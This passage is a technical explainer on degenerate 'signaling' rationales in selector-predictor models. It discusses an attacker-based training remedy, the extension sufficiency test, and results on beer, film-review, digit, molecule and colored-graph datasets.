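If a full stop has come to mean "positive", the attacker can find one in any negative review. Genuine praise is harder to find there. Let P₁ be the share of positive reviews that contain a certain piece of positive evidence, and P₂ the share of negative reviews that contain it. By their calculation, training settles on a probability of

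p = 1 − P₂ / (2P₁ + 2P₂)

that a review with this evidence is positive. They assume that P₁ is at least as large as P₂, which makes p at least 0.75, so the predictor can still use real evidence.

However, the formula also gives 0.75 for a full stop that occurs in every review. The remedy makes the signal less attractive than real evidence but does not erase it. Praise that occurs in 90% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones has a p of 0.95. When the selector picks it from a positive review, the loss is 0.07 bits, compared with 0.42 bits for the full stop.

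In the experiments, the attacker usually succeeded against a predictor without this protection. With the protection, the success rate fell to about 50%, no better than random guessing. The table gives F1 against human markings for rationales of about 10%, 20% and 30% of the text.

| Beer aspect | MMI | MMI with attacker | Folded rationalization | Folded rationalization with attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
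| Appearance | 48.8 / 72.1 / 65.7 | 57.8 / 76.2 / 73.3 | 50.8 / 80.2 / 72.3 | 57.7 / 82.7 / 74.6 |
| Aroma | 63.7 / 49.8 / 52.0 | 66.6 / 54.5 / 57.0 | 64.2 / 69.4 / 53.2 | 66.9 / 71.2 / 55.1 |
| Palate | 58.7 / 58.8 / 41.5 | 62.0 / 59.7 / 43.7 | 60.2 / 51.7 / 40.1 | 62.6 / 53.7 / 44.2 |

The attacker improved F1 in all 18 comparisons, by 0.9 to 9.0 points, and in all six on hotel reviews. Each result comes from a single random seed, and MMI's scores can vary widely between runs, so any one gain could be luck, but gains in all 24 comparisons are harder to explain by luck. On two graph datasets, with five seeds each, the gains of 1.4 to 3.6 points were about as large as the variation between runs. No experiment added the attacker to InvRat.

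Azzolin and colleagues object that the assumption behind the remedy suits text better than graphs. In their example, blue nodes are evidence for a positive label, but nearly every negative graph also contains some. P₁ and P₂ are then almost equal, so a blue node has no advantage over the violet one.

Other remedies address different signals. Ellinson and colleagues replace the unselected values with random draws from the data, which leaves no blanks to interpret. The third network from 2019 would expose the violet node, because the remaining red and blue nodes still reveal the label. But that network also rewards the selector for including spurious features, as in the film reviews with planted punctuation. The invariance penalty, by contrast, can exclude unstable features but not signals. LECI combines an opponent of each kind, but Azzolin and colleagues did not test it for degenerate rationales.

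### The extension sufficiency test

Common tests of faithfulness can miss a degenerate rationale. Removing the violet node changes the predictor's output, so the node appears necessary. If only the green node remains, the graph has no red or blue nodes. The selector treats this tie as negative, so the prediction stays the same and the green node appears sufficient.

Azzolin and colleagues therefore propose the extension sufficiency test (EST), which also tries the graphs in between:

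EST(Z, G) = max of d(f(G), f(G′)) over all G′ with Z ⊆ G′ ⊆ G.

Here G is the original graph, Z its rationale, f the whole model including the selector, and d a measure of the difference between two predictions. In practice, the test keeps the rationale, drops each node outside it with probability one half, and then does the same with the remaining edges outside it. It does this 50 times per graph, running the whole model each time, and rejects the rationale if any prediction has a different label or is close to undecided.

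This works more often when the original decision was close. Suppose a graph has 60 blue and 40 red nodes, and the rationale is the violet node. A single round of deletions has a 2.8% chance of removing blue's lead, so 50 rounds expose the rationale about 76% of the time. With 70 blue and 30 red nodes, 50 rounds expose it only 0.2% of the time. The test can therefore miss many rationales that are just as meaningless as the ones it rejects.

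People can also produce degenerate rationales deliberately, and the test rejected 48% to 100% of such rationales, depending on the model and dataset.

### What ordinary training produced

The table shows models that Azzolin and colleagues trained in the ordinary way, with settings that encouraged short rationales. SMGNN penalizes every selected node. The researchers added one isolated comma and one isolated full stop to each sentence in the film-review data, so neither mark reveals the verdict. The last column describes the runs the researchers illustrate.

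| Data | Method | Accuracy (%) | Rejected by EST (%) | Typical rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored nodes | GSAT | 100.0 | 59.3 | one red or one blue node |
| | DIR, 1% of nodes | 98.0 | 70.2 | violet node (negative) or one blue node (positive) |
| | SMGNN | 98.9 | 86.8 | green and violet nodes (negative) |
| Handwritten digits | GSAT | 94.7 | 2.4 | the digit and some background |
| | SMGNN | 86.8 | 99.5 | background |
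| Molecules | GSAT | 80.6 | 64.5 | common atoms such as carbon |
| | SMGNN | 77.9 | 75.2 | common atoms such as carbon |
| Film reviews | GSAT | 84.0 | 0.0 | the whole sentence |
| | DIR, 10% of words | 82.5 | 49.5 | comma and full stop (negative), often words like "it" (positive) |
| | SMGNN | 83.0 | 4.3 | emotional words |

DIR's results matter most here because it is an invariance method. It normally keeps much more of the input, 60% in the same researchers' ordinary runs on the film reviews. Limiting it to 10% lowered accuracy only from 84.3% to 82.5%. For a sentence that called a plot "nothing but boilerplate clichés", the rationale was the comma and the full stop. DIR's training did not prevent this, but the researchers ran no version without the variance term, so the experiment can't show whether that term made such rationales more or less common. The small limit did not always lead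 to signaling. On digits and molecules, DIR's accuracy fell to 20.0% and 53.5%, and the researchers did not test its rationales.

Other tests gave better results. GSAT selected the digits in the digit images, and SMGNN selected words such as "worst", "preachy" and "poorly" from negative film reviews. But SMGNN selected the background of the digit images, so a good result on one dataset does not guarantee a good result on another. The successes are compatible with the theorem, which proves that degenerate solutions with the lowest loss exist but not that training will find them.

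### What a passed test leaves open

GSAT's perfect result on the film reviews is misleading because its rationale was the whole sentence, which left nothing to delete. EST cannot detect irrelevant material in a rationale that also contains the real evidence. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) proves that the whole input always passes tests based on deletion.

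For some labels, even an arbitrary fragment of the input is sufficient by this standard. They give the example of graphs without cycles. Deleting nodes or edges cannot create a cycle, so any single node is a sufficient rationale. The same would be true of a classifier that flags a tweet only if it contains a listed swear word. Deleting words from an unflagged tweet cannot cause it to be flagged, so even an empty rationale would be sufficient.

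A rejection isn't conclusive either, because deletions can produce graphs unlike any in the training data, and that alone may change the prediction. Azzolin and colleagues accept some false rejections to reduce the risk of trusting a bad explanation. On models trained to select all the relevant nodes, EST rejected at most 7% of the rationales on average. A test that swapped complements, like the one in the group's 2025 paper, rejected between 35% and 93%.

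EST also deletes material but never adds any. The word "great" suggests a positive review, but not inside "not great". Weinbauer and colleagues searched ten datasets for examples that are contained in another example with a different label, and found some in nine of them. In a set of film-review sentences and phrases, 21% of examples were of this kind. No selection from such an example can guarantee its label in every larger text that contains the selection.

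No published study appears to have run EST on InvRat. On text, this would mean keeping the rationale, deleting random words outside it, and rerunning the selector.
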